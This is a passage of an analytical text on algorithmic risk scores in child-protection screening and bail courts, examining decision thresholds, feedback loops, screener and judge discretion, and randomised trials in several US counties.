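As in Northampton, when a score predicts something the authorities do, officials can make the prediction come true, even just by choosing whom to investigate. In a hypothetical county, the children in 200 families are in equal danger, and one investigation in ten ends in a removal. Half of the families have long records and high scores, and the county investigates 70 of those 100 but only 30 of the 100 with low scores. Seven high-scoring families and three low-scoring ones then lose a child. Anyone who checked the scores against removals would conclude that the high-scoring families were more than twice as dangerous, though the whole difference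 came from the county's choice of whom to investigate.

Allegheny avoids this error by building and testing the model only on investigated reports and by hiding the score from investigators. In the example, the removal rate among investigated families is 10 per cent in both groups, so the false difference disappears.

A slower feedback loop is still possible, because an investigation adds to a family's record even when it finds nothing, and a longer record may raise the family's score the next time somebody calls the hotline. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research on how agencies watch some families too closely and make arbitrary decisions about them, which then become embedded in tools such as Allegheny's. The size of this effect depends on how much weight a model gives to past investigations that found nothing. An agency could measure it by recalculating its scores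 without those investigations.

A target outside the agency's control creates the opposite problem. If a county's model predicts injuries and its investigators are good at preventing them, the highest-scoring children will have fewer injuries than forecast. The model would then look less accurate the more injuries it helped prevent. In both cases, comparing forecasts with later events is misleading. The county has to say which harm it wants to prevent, then estimate how often that harm would occur if nobody intervened.

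### How much risk is enough

Suppose an agency has settled on a harm, such as a serious injury within six months, and has a model that gives a sound estimate of its probability, p. Let a needless investigation cost one unit and a missed harm cost r units. The number r is how many needless investigations the agency would accept to avoid missing one harm. Assume for the moment that a correct decision costs nothing, and that investigating a child who would otherwise come to harm always prevents it. Then:

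expected cost of investigating = 1 − p

expected cost of closing the report = r × p

Investigating is better when r × p is greater than 1 − p. Adding p to both sides gives (1 + r) × p > 1, so the agency should

investigate when p > 1 / (1 + r)

In a hypothetical case, two screeners receive the same report, which has a 12 per cent risk. One thinks missing a harm is 19 times as bad as a needless investigation, and the other thinks it is three times as bad.

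| | Screener with r = 19 | Screener with r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5% | 25% |
| Expected cost of investigating | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Expected cost of closing | 2.28 | 0.36 |
| Decision | Investigate | Close |

Both screeners believed the score, and each drew the right conclusion from it given their own values. Without an agreed r, their supervisor can't say which of them made a mistake. Telling them to rely more on the score would not help, since they already rely on it completely.

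Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the first formal medical versions of this reasoning to papers that Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975 and 1980. They also cite a guideline from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, which recommended considering preventive drugs for a woman whose predicted chance of invasive breast cancer in the next five years was above 1.66 per cent. In the formula above, that threshold corresponds to an r of about 59, or higher if the drugs prevent only some cancers. A patient who dreads the side effects more than the guideline's panel did can see the figure and disagree with it.

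When r is unsettled, researchers sometimes try several values. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses the same formula to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence. It sets out seven values for the relative weight of the two errors, from 0.1 to 9, giving thresholds from 91 per cent down to 10 per cent. A kidney with an even chance of belonging in the sequence would stay in it under some of those values and leave it under others.

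Among other things, the simple formula ignores the fact that investigations don't prevent every harm. If they prevent only a share e of it, the threshold becomes 1 / (1 + e × r). With r at 19 and investigations that prevent a quarter of the harm, the threshold rises from 5 to about 17 per cent. The stricter screener should then close the 12 per cent report as well, even though her view of how bad a missed injury is hasn't changed. An agency therefore needs to estimate how much harm its investigations prevent before it can say how much risk justifies one.

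The right threshold can also differ between families, because mistakes harm some more than others. Dominitz and Manski allow for a separate threshold for each kind of person, and worry about the common practice of using one conventional cutoff, such as 50 per cent, for everyone. They also show that a threshold that would be best with a correct model may be a poor choice when the model is wrong, so publishing r would not be enough for an agency whose probabilities are badly off.

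Allegheny's screeners face a more basic difficulty because the score they see on a coloured bar is only a rank. A screener who wants to act on any risk above 5 per cent can't tell which scores correspond to that risk. She has to guess what a 14 means, and her colleague may guess differently.

### The same score and different decisions in Allegheny

Cheng and Chouldechova studied 28,736 reports that Allegheny received between December 2016 and December 2019, excluding those in which staff had no choice. Seventy-six people screened the reports. Eleven were senior, meaning they had handled at least 300 reports before the county introduced the tool and at least 300 afterwards. Sixteen were junior, meaning they had started after the tool was introduced. The other 49 were temporary staff or others with smaller caseloads. Senior and junior screeners received reports with almost the same average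 score, 13.3 and 13.0 respectively.

Senior screeners sent more families to investigation than junior screeners did at every score. The study's regression estimates imply that, at a score of 13, a senior screener was about 12 percentage points more likely than a junior one to screen a report in. Adjusting for the month, the supervisor and the recorded features of the report, such as the children's ages and the type of allegation, reduces the gap to about 6 points, compared with an overall screen-in rate of 42 per cent. If junior screeners had decided as senior ones did, nearly 600 more reports would have gone to investigation over the three years.

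The adjusted gap shrinks from almost 10 points at the lowest score, 1, to about 4 points at a score of 20, because junior screeners' decisions followed the score more closely.

Unequal thresholds would explain these figures. Senior screeners may fear a missed case more than their junior colleagues do. But they may also be better at spotting danger in a file, in which case they could share the junior screeners' threshold and still investigate more often. Supervisors also told the researchers that they sometimes give more complex reports to experienced staff, and Cheng and Chouldechova can't rule out that this accounts for the gap. The researchers don't say which group decided better, because they had no good measure of whether children had been maltreated.

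The county could distinguish between these explanations fairly cheaply by giving both groups the same 50 old files and asking each screener to write down the chance of serious harm before deciding whether to investigate. If the groups gave similar estimates but made different choices, they would be using different thresholds. Different estimates would mean the county has a training problem. The existing records contain only the choices, so they are consistent with the groups using different standards but don't prove it.

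### Risk ratings and case notes in Washington

In Washington State, some of the confusion appears within a single official's work. The Washington Assessment of Risk Model is an older tool in which the caseworker rates a family on a list of factors and gives an overall rating from 0 to 5. No computer derives the rating from records, so it isn't an advisory risk score in the usual sense. But *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* reports that more than 30 states adopted the model and that developers have since reused it in more complex algorithms.

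The study compares the ratings with caseworkers' notes on the same families, using about 2,000 older cases whose notes an earlier research project had turned into numbers. The ratings and notes often conflicted. When the notes described an unsafe home, the worker had rated that factor "no risk" in 31.5 per cent of cases. When the notes indicated no risk from the child's inability to protect himself or herself, the worker had rated that factor as at least a moderate risk in 45 per cent of cases. For medical evidence of medical neglect, however, workers had entered "no risk" in fewer than 4 per cent of the cases where the notes indicated a risk.

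The same person wrote the notes and filled in the ratings, and both can be right even when they differ, so these are not error rates. In one of the study's illustrations, a caseworker gives a high rating because they found that somebody had sexually abused a child, but the notes record no continuing risk because the child's main carer has acted to protect the child. Other mismatches may come from faulty memory, circumstances that changed during the investigation, or the coding of the notes.

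According to the study, the model was meant to estimate the long-term chance that a family would come back to the agency's attention or that abuse would recur, while caseworkers focused on whether abuse was happening now. Nobody can decide whether the rating or the notes should prevail without knowing which of these questions the decision depends on. This mattered in practice because a rating of 3 or more led to a full investigation with a visit, while a lower one led to a brief review that did not require anyone to see the child.

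A parent's cooperation with the agency was more strongly associated with the overall rating than any other factor the researchers kept in their statistical model. Each step towards poorer cooperation was associated with about 50 per cent higher odds of a higher-risk classification. A father may be uncooperative because he is hiding something, because a caseworker was rude to him, or because he remembers his own years in foster care. Workers score this factor with no input from the parent. An agency writing a decision standard would have to state whether a parent's attitude counts as evidence of danger, and it might find its answer hard to defend.

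### Judges in four criminal courts

Judges explain their decisions aloud, so researchers can hear how a score figures in the explanation. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges between July 2022 and July 2023. The judges came from four large urban courts in different regions of the United States, each with its own bail tool. He also observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts, where a case might take five minutes.

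The judges all said they had a legal duty to impose the least restrictive conditions and another to protect public safety. They found the two hard to reconcile, and one called the task "a careful balancing act." As the judges described them, neither duty includes a figure for how likely a new crime must be to justify restricting a person's liberty.

Judges weighed scores when they found them useful. In most of the hearings Esthappan observed, the judge began by declaring that a statistically validated assessment guided the day's decisions. When a score was inconvenient, judges habitually said they were ruling "despite" it and added a perfunctory remark about the case. One judge said he found the score most useful when he had run into court without time to read the file. Another admitted that he sometimes cited a score to justify a bond the victim opposed.

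A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia rejected both a high score and a low one. A 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack had a high score because of a long criminal history, and the pretrial office recommended the strictest conditions. Garcia refused to impose them. Months later, Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was relying on a defendant's low score. The man faced a charge involving a gun with an extended magazine, and she ordered him detained.

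Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores selectively to justify punitive sanctions. The interviews support the claim of selective use more clearly than the claim that it serves punishment. Garcia's drug case ended in leniency, and the judge who used scores against victims' wishes was resisting calls to lock somebody up. Judges' fear of blame is better evidence of a punitive tilt, since Esthappan reports that they face no political consequences for jailing a low-scoring defendant. But the study relies mainly on what judges said about themselves, and it did not measure whether sanctions became harsher.

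Garcia gave recognisable reasons and may have been right both times. Another judge could have treated the long record as decisive, assumed that the charge already reflected the gun, and used the same phrase, "despite the score," to defend the opposite decisions.

### What nobody can check

Without an r, an agency can't even rank two of its own workers. Suppose that each handles 1,000 comparable reports, and that a later review somehow reveals every mistake:

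| | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|
| Needless investigations | 300 | 150 |
| Missed harms | 10 | 20 |
| Total cost if r = 19 | 490 | 530 |
| Total cost if r = 3 | 330 | 210 |

Worker A did better than Worker B if a missed harm is more than 15 times as bad as a needless investigation, and worse if it is less than 15 times as bad. Supervisors who override the score by closing high-scoring cases avoid some needless investigations but miss some harms, and whether that trade is worthwhile also depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a needless investigation.

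Evaluating a tool also requires a stated decision standard. In their analysis of bail decisions, Imai and colleagues compare judges' own decisions with decisions guided by the PSA under a range of assumptions, including how harmful it is to impose cash bail and how harmful a crime by somebody on cash bail is. This is a sensible way for researchers to avoid imposing their own values, but a court deciding whether to keep the tool has to choose one set of assumptions.

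Some overrides can be partly checked without a decision standard. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that Allegheny's workers overrode many scores that a software fault had miscalculated. The researchers could compare those decisions with the scores the tool should have shown. This is evidence that workers noticed something wrong with the scores, but it doesn't establish that the families they chose to investigate needed investigating.

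Written reasons are also hard to compare without a stated standard. One supervisor closes a case because "grandmother now lives in the home", and another keeps a similar case open because of "long history". Both facts are relevant, but a reviewer can't tell whether the grandmother's presence should have outweighed the history without knowing what harm the county is trying to prevent and how likely that harm must be to keep a case open.

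The person affected loses the most when no standard is stated. If a judge detains a defendant "despite" a low score, the defendant's lawyer doesn't know what would have changed the result. Suppose instead that the court had said it detains people only when the chance of a violent arrest before trial exceeds 10 per cent and no lesser condition would bring it below that. The lawyer could then argue that the gun in the case belonged to somebody else, that electronic monitoring would reduce the risk enough, or that 10 per cent is too low a bar for jailing somebody who hasn't been convicted. Voters and legislators could make the last argument too.

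Agencies have an understandable reason not to publish a threshold. A county that announces a threshold of 5 per cent admits it will close a report with a 4 per cent chance of serious injury, and newspapers would repeat that figure after a child's death. A county without a published threshold also closes such reports, because it can't investigate everyone, but it leaves the choice of which ones to whichever employee takes the call.

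A score can be useful without a published threshold. The teams in Grimon and Mills' trial seem to have benefited from the score without treating any level of it as decisive. But detecting that benefit across thousands of children required a randomised trial and hospital records, and a team could not have used the average result to explain to the parents in one case why it chose to investigate them.

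### Reasons that nobody foresaw

Defenders of discretion can reply that any standard written in advance will omit something that matters. In Garcia's cases, a rule based on the score would have imposed strict conditions on a 62-year-old with a trace of crack and released a man with a weapon she described as a killing machine. The rule's drafters could add a clause about magazines afterwards, but the next decision might depend on a baby who needs a breathing machine, or a witness who has just moved out of fear.

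A published standard can also be precise and wrong. If a county adopted an r of 19 but applied it to the chance of court-ordered removal, every screener would use the same mistaken test for every family. Screeners who disagreed with one another would get at least some of those cases right.

This reply is persuasive about facts, and it explains why a score should stay advisory, but it is a much weaker defence of letting each official choose r. When a violent uncle moves in, the chance of harm goes up, and only a person who has heard about him can take that into account. But how bad it is to miss a broken arm doesn't depend on which screener is on duty. Occasionally an unforeseen fact does change how bad a mistake would be, for example if a mother is recovering from a breakdown and a surprise visit could set her back. The screener can then give that reason, and others can judge whether it is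 a good one.

### A presumption with recorded reasons

An agency can allow for such facts by stating a presumption and having officials record why they depart from it. A county might tell its screeners to investigate whenever the estimated chance of serious injury within six months exceeds 5 per cent, unless they write down a fact that changes the estimate, the likely benefits or drawbacks of a visit, or the county's legal power to make one.

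Under that rule, the screener with an r of 3 could no longer close the 12 per cent report just because she minds missed harms less than her colleague does. She could close it by writing that a caseworker saw the children last week and found them safe, and that she now puts the chance at about 3 per cent. A reviewer could look up the visit and ask whether it justifies so large a drop. If the screener thinks 5 per cent is the wrong threshold, she can take that up with her managers, who would have to defend it as a threshold that applies to everyone.

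Allegheny's high-risk protocol comes close to this, although supervisors set it aside more than a third of the time in Cheng and Chouldechova's data. But unless the county also says how much danger a score of 18 represents and why that is too much, a reviewer cannot tell whether a supervisor's reason for closing a case was good enough.

The quality of the reasons matters too. Kentucky's judges could satisfy their duty by writing "flight risk", and the judges in Esthappan's courts could satisfy theirs with little more than the word "despite". To give a useful reason, an official has to name a fact and explain what it changes. This need not add much work, because Allegheny's screeners already spend 25 to 35 minutes on each call, including the report for their supervisor. The agency would also have to ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where officials followed the presumption, so that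 they couldn't be sure of avoiding the task by agreeing.

Recording reasons would also let the county improve the standard. If screeners keep closing cases because of a recent visit, and those children turn out to be safe, the county can add recent visits to the rule. It is unclear whether officials would make better decisions under such a presumption. A trial could test this by giving every team the same score but only half of them a stated threshold.

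## Why similar child-protection tools had different effects

Douglas County, Colorado, gave its child-protection workers a tool much like the one Grimon and Mills tested, but the workers hardly ever changed a decision because of it. Grimon and Mills ran their trial in Larimer County, also in Colorado, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The Centre for Social Data Analytics worked on both tools, which predict the same outcome and use the same 1-to-20 scale.

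### The Douglas County trial

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman tested the Douglas tool in a randomised trial. As in Larimer, teams of caseworkers meet to discuss new reports, and the county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Having the score cut the time spent on each report by about 5 per cent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Douglas teams spent about 12 minutes on an average report, so they saved a little over half a minute.

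The trial's effect on decisions was also small. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams with the score investigated slightly more of the high-risk families and were no less likely to close low-risk reports. The researchers suggest that workers may have feared missing a child in danger.

Nobody can tell from the sister trial whether the extra investigations made children safer, because returning families could change groups, which makes any difference between the groups harder to detect. Suppose a family comes up three times, with an even chance each time that the team can see its score. If the first team couldn't see the score, there is still a 75 per cent chance that the second or third team could.

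### What the Douglas workers said about the score

Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the trial's researchers, also studied transcripts of the teams' meetings. The county videotaped 52 meetings, and 41 of the recordings survived. The transcripts cover 207 reports, and teams had access to a score for only some of them.

The workers followed a fixed order. They spent about three minutes on the family's history and four and a half on the new report, then talked for about three minutes and reached a provisional decision. Teams with access to the score opened it only after that, and the county told them to consider it before making the decision final.

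When the score agreed with the team's view, the workers noted this and moved on, never questioning the score. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated them, because they had to either investigate a report or close it. One worker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed how often the authorities removed children with each score, but no team in the transcripts used these rates to agree on a level of risk that called for an investigation.

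Workers examined the score most closely when it conflicted with their own judgment, but they usually looked for reasons it was wrong. One team closed a report of suspected neglect despite a score of 19. A worker argued that the boy wasn't malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually made it home from school. Another team dismissed a 19 because the parents' drug problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Another worker admitted being surprised by a score but said "it doesn't really actually change my mind."

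Some of these objections were sound, since the model did leave out the new allegation. In other cases, workers wrongly assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score. The Douglas model didn't use criminal records, so discounting a high score for that reason would be a mistake.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, and both changes were towards investigating. In one, a team had closed a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After the team saw the score of 16, a worker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing the score of 20, the team contacted the colleagues handling that case and proposed investigating the two reports together.

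If teams had a score for about half of the 207 reports, two changes would be about 2 per cent of the scored reports, almost the same rate as in the invented example of 1,000 cases at the start. With so few cases, though, the true rate could be from well below 1 per cent to about 7 per cent.

The researchers also found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate, but this is limited evidence about why the tools' effects differed. The estimate is so imprecise that a family scoring ten points higher than another could have anywhere from 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of an investigation. In Larimer, where children seem to have benefited, there was also almost no association, whether or not teams could see the score.

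The transcripts are better evidence, because they record what workers said at the time rather than what they remembered later. They support the view that officials take in a score and then decide as they did before, at least in the first months after a tool is introduced. Workers showed little sign of deferring to the score. One team, though, worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score", which suggests that fear of blame could matter more once managers begin checking decisions against scores. The workers knew that researchers were watching them, so they may have argued their cases more carefully than usual.

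### A western county with scores only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a larger county, which introduced its tool in December 2021. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers have an hour to discuss up to four reports. They can close a report, send it for an informal assessment, or order a formal investigation. A formal finding of abuse or neglect usually puts the person responsible on a state register, which can bar them from certain jobs, so a parent has much more at stake in a formal investigation than in an informal assessment.

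Only morning teams could see the score. Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that seeing it led teams to close more low-risk reports and send some others for an assessment instead of a formal investigation. They found no increase in investigations of high-risk families, and the effects faded after the early months.

These conclusions depend on how much the two sessions differed before the tool was introduced. The researchers couldn't tell, because they lacked reliable records of which session handled each report before December 2021. They describe a difference-in-differences design in their methods section, but write in their discussion of limitations that unreliable timestamps made one impossible.

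After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48 per cent of children and afternoon teams 37 per cent, a gap of 11 points. If the gap had been 8 points before, the tool would have raised the morning rate by 3 points, but if it had been 14, the tool would have lowered the rate by 3. The researchers had no figure for the earlier gap, so they had to rely on adjusting for differences between the sessions, such as the supervisor, the type of allegation and who made the report. Their main regressions use 6,845 observations, far fewer than the 130,000 in the full data.

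The paper is also inconsistent about low-risk families. Its fully adjusted estimates imply that the tool lowered the screen-in rate by about 9 percentage points for low-risk reports and 2 for very-low-risk ones. Yet one passage attributes the overall result to higher rates for these same two groups. The direction of the effect on low-risk families is therefore less certain than the abstract suggests.

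The results for children conflict too. In one table, the share of children reported again within 720 days is 3 points lower where teams used the tool. In another, it is 5 points higher, at 56 per cent against 51. Removals within 75 days were also higher where teams used the tool, at 0.36 per cent against 0.13, but those percentages represent only about 16 and 10 children. All these figures compare reports where teams consulted the score with reports where they didn't, so the differences may reflect the kinds of families whose scores teams could or chose to look up.

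Haim and Vaithianathan also ran a test that doesn't depend on the session labels. The screen showed a colour and a risk category beside the score, so they compared families just above and just below each boundary between categories. At most boundaries, decisions hardly differed. Families just above the boundary between high and very high risk, where the colour changes from orange to red, were more likely to get an investigation, and more likely to get a formal one. But families just above the boundary between very low and low risk were less likely to get one, which is hard to explain as a response to a warning. With four boundaries and two outcomes, there were eight comparisons. If these were independent, chance alone would produce at least one apparently significant result about a third of the time.

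The tool's effects, though uncertain, appeared to fade even as teams recorded using it more. Workers may have kept looking up a number they had learned to ignore. Or they may have learned from the scores how to read a family's history and used that skill in the afternoon too, so that decisions improved in both sessions and the gap between them closed. The tool would have been worth the county's money only in the second case. Researchers could test this because the data include the scores that afternoon teams never saw. If workers had learned from the tool, afternoon decisions should have moved closer to those scores over time.

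This county's model closely resembles those from Vaithianathan's centre and, like the Douglas model, has 460 predictors. Vaithianathan therefore has an interest in the results, although she and Haim acknowledge that the effects were modest and may have been fading.

### The four counties compared

The other trial with favourable results took place in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where Baron and colleagues gave scores to supervisors. The four studies differ in much more than their results:

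| | Douglas | Western county | Larimer | Northampton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage of decision | Whether to investigate a new report | Whether to investigate, and how formally | Whether to investigate a new report | Which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Who saw the score | Team of caseworkers | Supervisor leading a team | Team of about five, usually told by a supervisor | Supervisors |
| Before or after forming a view | After a provisional decision | During the meeting, in no stated order | After hearing the allegation, before deliberating | Alongside the case records |
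| Voluntary or required | Teams had to open it but could disagree | Voluntary | Voluntary, with encouragement | Supervisors kept their discretion |
| Effect on decisions | Slightly more investigations of high-risk families | Small, fading and uncertain in direction | Same number of investigations, but apparently of different children | More foster placements and services for the highest-risk children |
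| Effect on children | Trial too weak to tell | Conflicting figures | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer later reports |

The comparison makes it unlikely that the tools were less successful in some counties simply because workers there didn't look at the score. Douglas told its teams to open it. Assuming no afternoon team had access, teams in the western county recorded using it for about three-quarters of the children in morning sessions, close to the 73 per cent in Larimer.

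Accuracy can't explain the difference between Larimer and the western county either, since the AUC was 0.76 in both. Deciding in teams can't explain it alone, because all three counties do that, but it might help in combination with something that only Larimer had.

### Timing, training and room for change

The clearest difference between Douglas and Larimer is when workers saw the score. In Larimer, the team saw it before deliberating, so it could still influence the discussion. In Douglas, workers saw it after they had read the history it summarised and agreed on a decision. By then the score couldn't save them any reading, and a worker persuaded by it would have had to reopen the group's decision.

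This explanation fits both the Douglas transcripts and Grimon and Mills' account of redirected attention. But neither trial varied the timing, so the evidence for it comes from comparing two counties that also differ in other ways.

A county might also want to keep showing the score late because workers then have to think for themselves first. Their provisional decisions give the agency a record of what they decided before seeing the score, and the same kind of record would settle the question about Spain's police. In Larimer, nobody knows what a team would have decided in a particular case without the score.

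Training may also explain the different effects. Douglas required a three-hour session, yet some workers admitted they hadn't read the materials, and others didn't know what the scores meant. Larimer's workers practised on examples before the trial. After the trial, their supervisors correctly recalled that the score only summarised a family's history.

Even so, knowing more about the tool might not have made the Douglas workers more open to it. Like the Larimer workers, they had learned that the score left out the new allegation. Knowing this seems to have helped the Larimer workers see which part of the assessment was their job, but it gave the Douglas workers a reason to dismiss any score they disliked. Timing could explain the difference, since a team that learns about the omission before deliberating can set out to assess the allegation itself, while a team that has already decided can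 use the omission to defend its decision.

Screeners' experience may also matter. Cheng and Chouldechova found that Allegheny's newer screeners followed the score more closely than senior ones, so the same tool and training might have a larger effect in a county with many recent recruits. The four studies can't separate the effect of experience from that of training.

A score, however accurate, also can't change much when the law or the facts have already settled a case. In the western county, state rules require a formal investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse. Douglas teams justified four closures by saying that the families were already in contact with social workers or that the parents had already been referred to a substance-abuse counsellor.

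Northampton's supervisors may have had more room to act on a high score, since foster placements and services rose for the highest-risk children. But the results don't establish that scores have more effect at that stage than when a team is deciding whether to visit a family, because Grimon and Mills estimate that their Larimer trial had only about a 20 per cent chance of detecting a 15 per cent change in removals. The Larimer score could have changed how many children went into foster care without the trial detecting it, so the two counties may differ less than their results suggest.

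### Outcomes, statistical power and chance

If researchers had studied Larimer as they studied Douglas and the western county, by looking mainly at workers' decisions, they would probably have concluded that workers took in the score and kept working as before.

Grimon and Mills saw the benefit in Larimer only in hospital records and in the injuries that investigators found. The Douglas trial lacked the statistical power to detect such effects, and Haim and Vaithianathan relied on later reports and removals. So Larimer's tool may look more successful largely because researchers there measured different outcomes. This is the most important caution in comparing the studies, because an agency that looked only at decision data might abandon a tool that was protecting children.

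It doesn't follow that the other two tools had undetected benefits. In Larimer, children could benefit only if teams changed which families they investigated. The Douglas transcripts show that teams changed almost nothing after they opened the score, so any undetected benefit there would have required the score to influence the discussion before anyone saw it. That isn't impossible, because workers liked to guess the score and may have started to think about family history in terms of the factors the model used. But they could have done the same when no score was available, in which case comparing teams with and without the score would miss the effect.

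The two favourable trials don't quite confirm each other either. Northampton's officials shifted their efforts towards the highest-scoring children, and Larimer's didn't. Each trial's main result was on a measure where the other found little or, for hospital visits, reported nothing in its summary of results. Both results may be right, but they would reflect different ways of using a score.

Chance could account for much of the remaining contrast. Grimon and Mills estimated that the tool in Larimer reduced the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations. Even if that is exactly the true effect, the uncertainty around their estimate implies that an identical trial would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant effect at the 5 per cent level. If two counties ran the same trial of an equally good tool, about half the time one would find a significant benefit and the other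 would not. Grimon and Mills report a higher power, 85 per cent, but they use a 10 per cent significance level and assumptions about how similar children in one household are.

Small decisions about the data can have a similar effect. An earlier draft of the Larimer paper reported that access to the score slightly weakened the link between a family's risk score and its chance of an investigation (p = 0.098). The finding disappeared when the researchers removed 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow group. Removing them was reasonable because the group's notes confirmed that its workers hadn't consulted the tool.

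We can't tell from existing data how much of the difference comes from timing, training or room for change, because there are only four counties and they differ in all three. A new trial could isolate timing by showing every team the score before the discussion for half of the families and after a provisional decision for the other half. The workers, training and law would then be the same for both groups.

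If early display lowered the harm index by 0.05 standard deviations more than late display, such a trial would need about 9,200 children for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, assuming the data were as variable as Larimer's. Enrolling that many children at the pace of the Larimer trial would take nearly three years. If the difference were half as large, the trial would need about 37,000 children, so several counties would have to take part.

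## Whether overrides add knowledge or error

When the Douglas teams set aside a high score, some of their reasons were good, but others were based on a mistake about what the model counted. Discretion protects people from the tool's errors if officials usually know something relevant that the score leaves out, but otherwise it restores the errors that the agency bought the tool to reduce. Two American studies have examined this question using real decisions, one in a bail court and one at Allegheny's hotline, with seemingly opposite results.

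### Grading bail judges against the tool

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges there receive a short report that scores the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6, as it was in about 16 per cent of cases. Otherwise it recommends release, often with regular check-ins. The report also contains facts that the tool does not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant has a telephone, and any warning from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes and which the defendant joins by video from jail.

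Twelve per cent of the people the tool recommended releasing stayed in jail, and 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining went free. The study counts both groups as overrides, although some people in the first group may have stayed in jail only because they couldn't pay bail.

A judge might override the tool because she is more or less willing to take risks than its designers were, or because she disagrees with it about who is dangerous. Only the second kind of disagreement tests her knowledge, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate:

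difference = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − estimated misconduct rate if the tool had released the same share

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 later miss court or are arrested again. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge did worse than the tool. She and the tool probably agree about most of the 80, so the three extra cases come from the few defendants on whom they differ. A stricter judge who released only the 70 defendants with the lowest scores would match the tool exactly.

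This judge detained some of the 80 people with the lowest scores, so we can't observe what they would have done if released (the selective labels problem). The researchers again extended the pattern from strict judges to lenient ones, this time repeating the method for the people below each score cutoff. The lower cutoffs required little extrapolation, since at least one judge had generally released everybody below them.

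An estimated 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 per cent did worse than a lottery would have. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release.

The tool itself does only slightly better than random release, so the finding that many judges did worse than chance is less damning than it sounds. Releasing people at random would lead to an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 per cent, and releasing only those the tool recommends would lead to 13.8 per cent. The share of judges who did worse than chance is estimated at 70 per cent, but it could be anywhere from about 40 per cent to nearly all.

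Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. For the rate among all defendants to be 14.7 per cent, the people whom judges detained would have had a rate of only about 9 per cent, well below that of the people they released. That could be true, but the 14.7 per cent estimate has a margin of error of about two points. If it is two points too low, the rate among detained people would be about 20 per cent, and judges would appear to do better than choosing at random.

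The finding that most judges did worse than the tool holds up better. In a more cautious version, the researchers extended the pattern only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumed the best and worst about everyone else. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse. The results also don't seem to be mainly luck. A judge whose misconduct rate was one point above the tool's in the first half of her cases was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the second half. But the study, which Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, covers a single city, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that 62 judges is a small sample.

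Angelova and colleagues also note that the city could release every defendant and still have a lower misconduct rate than it has now. Total misconduct would rise, though, because more people would be free to commit it. By the study's figures, releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, and roughly 170 more defendants a year would miss court or face a new arrest.

### Why the law makes this grading possible

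Bail judges in this city may consider only facts that bear on the risk of pretrial misconduct. They can't detain somebody for refusing to admit guilt, for example. The misconduct rate among released defendants therefore measures how well the judges perform their legal duty. The same measure would have been unfair to Virginia's sentencing judges, because their leniency towards the young was lawful.

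Some bail judges may pursue other aims anyway. A judge who releases a risky defendant so that he can keep his job departs from her legal duty, but she may have judged the risk correctly. Judges may also care more about some kinds of misconduct than others. The researchers found similar results when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. They also split defendants by age, education or the seriousness of the charge, and most judges did worse in every group.

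These checks make it less likely that the judges were pursuing some unstated but sensible goal. But they can't rule out a goal that applies to all the groups, such as sparing people who care for a sick relative.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for people with similar scores and criminal records. The two groups differed in how they used information the tool did not have. The less skilled judges were harsher towards defendants who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither was a strong predictor of misconduct. They were also more likely to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, which did predict misconduct.

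The less skilled judges also accounted for the tendency to become stricter after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime. A different judge had usually released that person before trial, so the arrest provided almost no information about the next defendant. Over the following four shifts, the less skilled judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the research bureau that first circulated the study, shows a drop of about 12 points for the less skilled judges by the second shift.

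Better judges also used money bail less and other conditions more. For defendants of similar risk, they were 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. In the researchers' survey, these judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances.

This complicates the claim that these judges were better at prediction. The method assumes a defendant will behave the same after release whichever judge releases him. If drug treatment prevents some misconduct, the defendants released by a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate, even if she is no better than her colleagues at identifying who is dangerous. She would still deserve credit, but the result would be a reason for an agency to offer more treatment rather than to give such judges more freedom to override.

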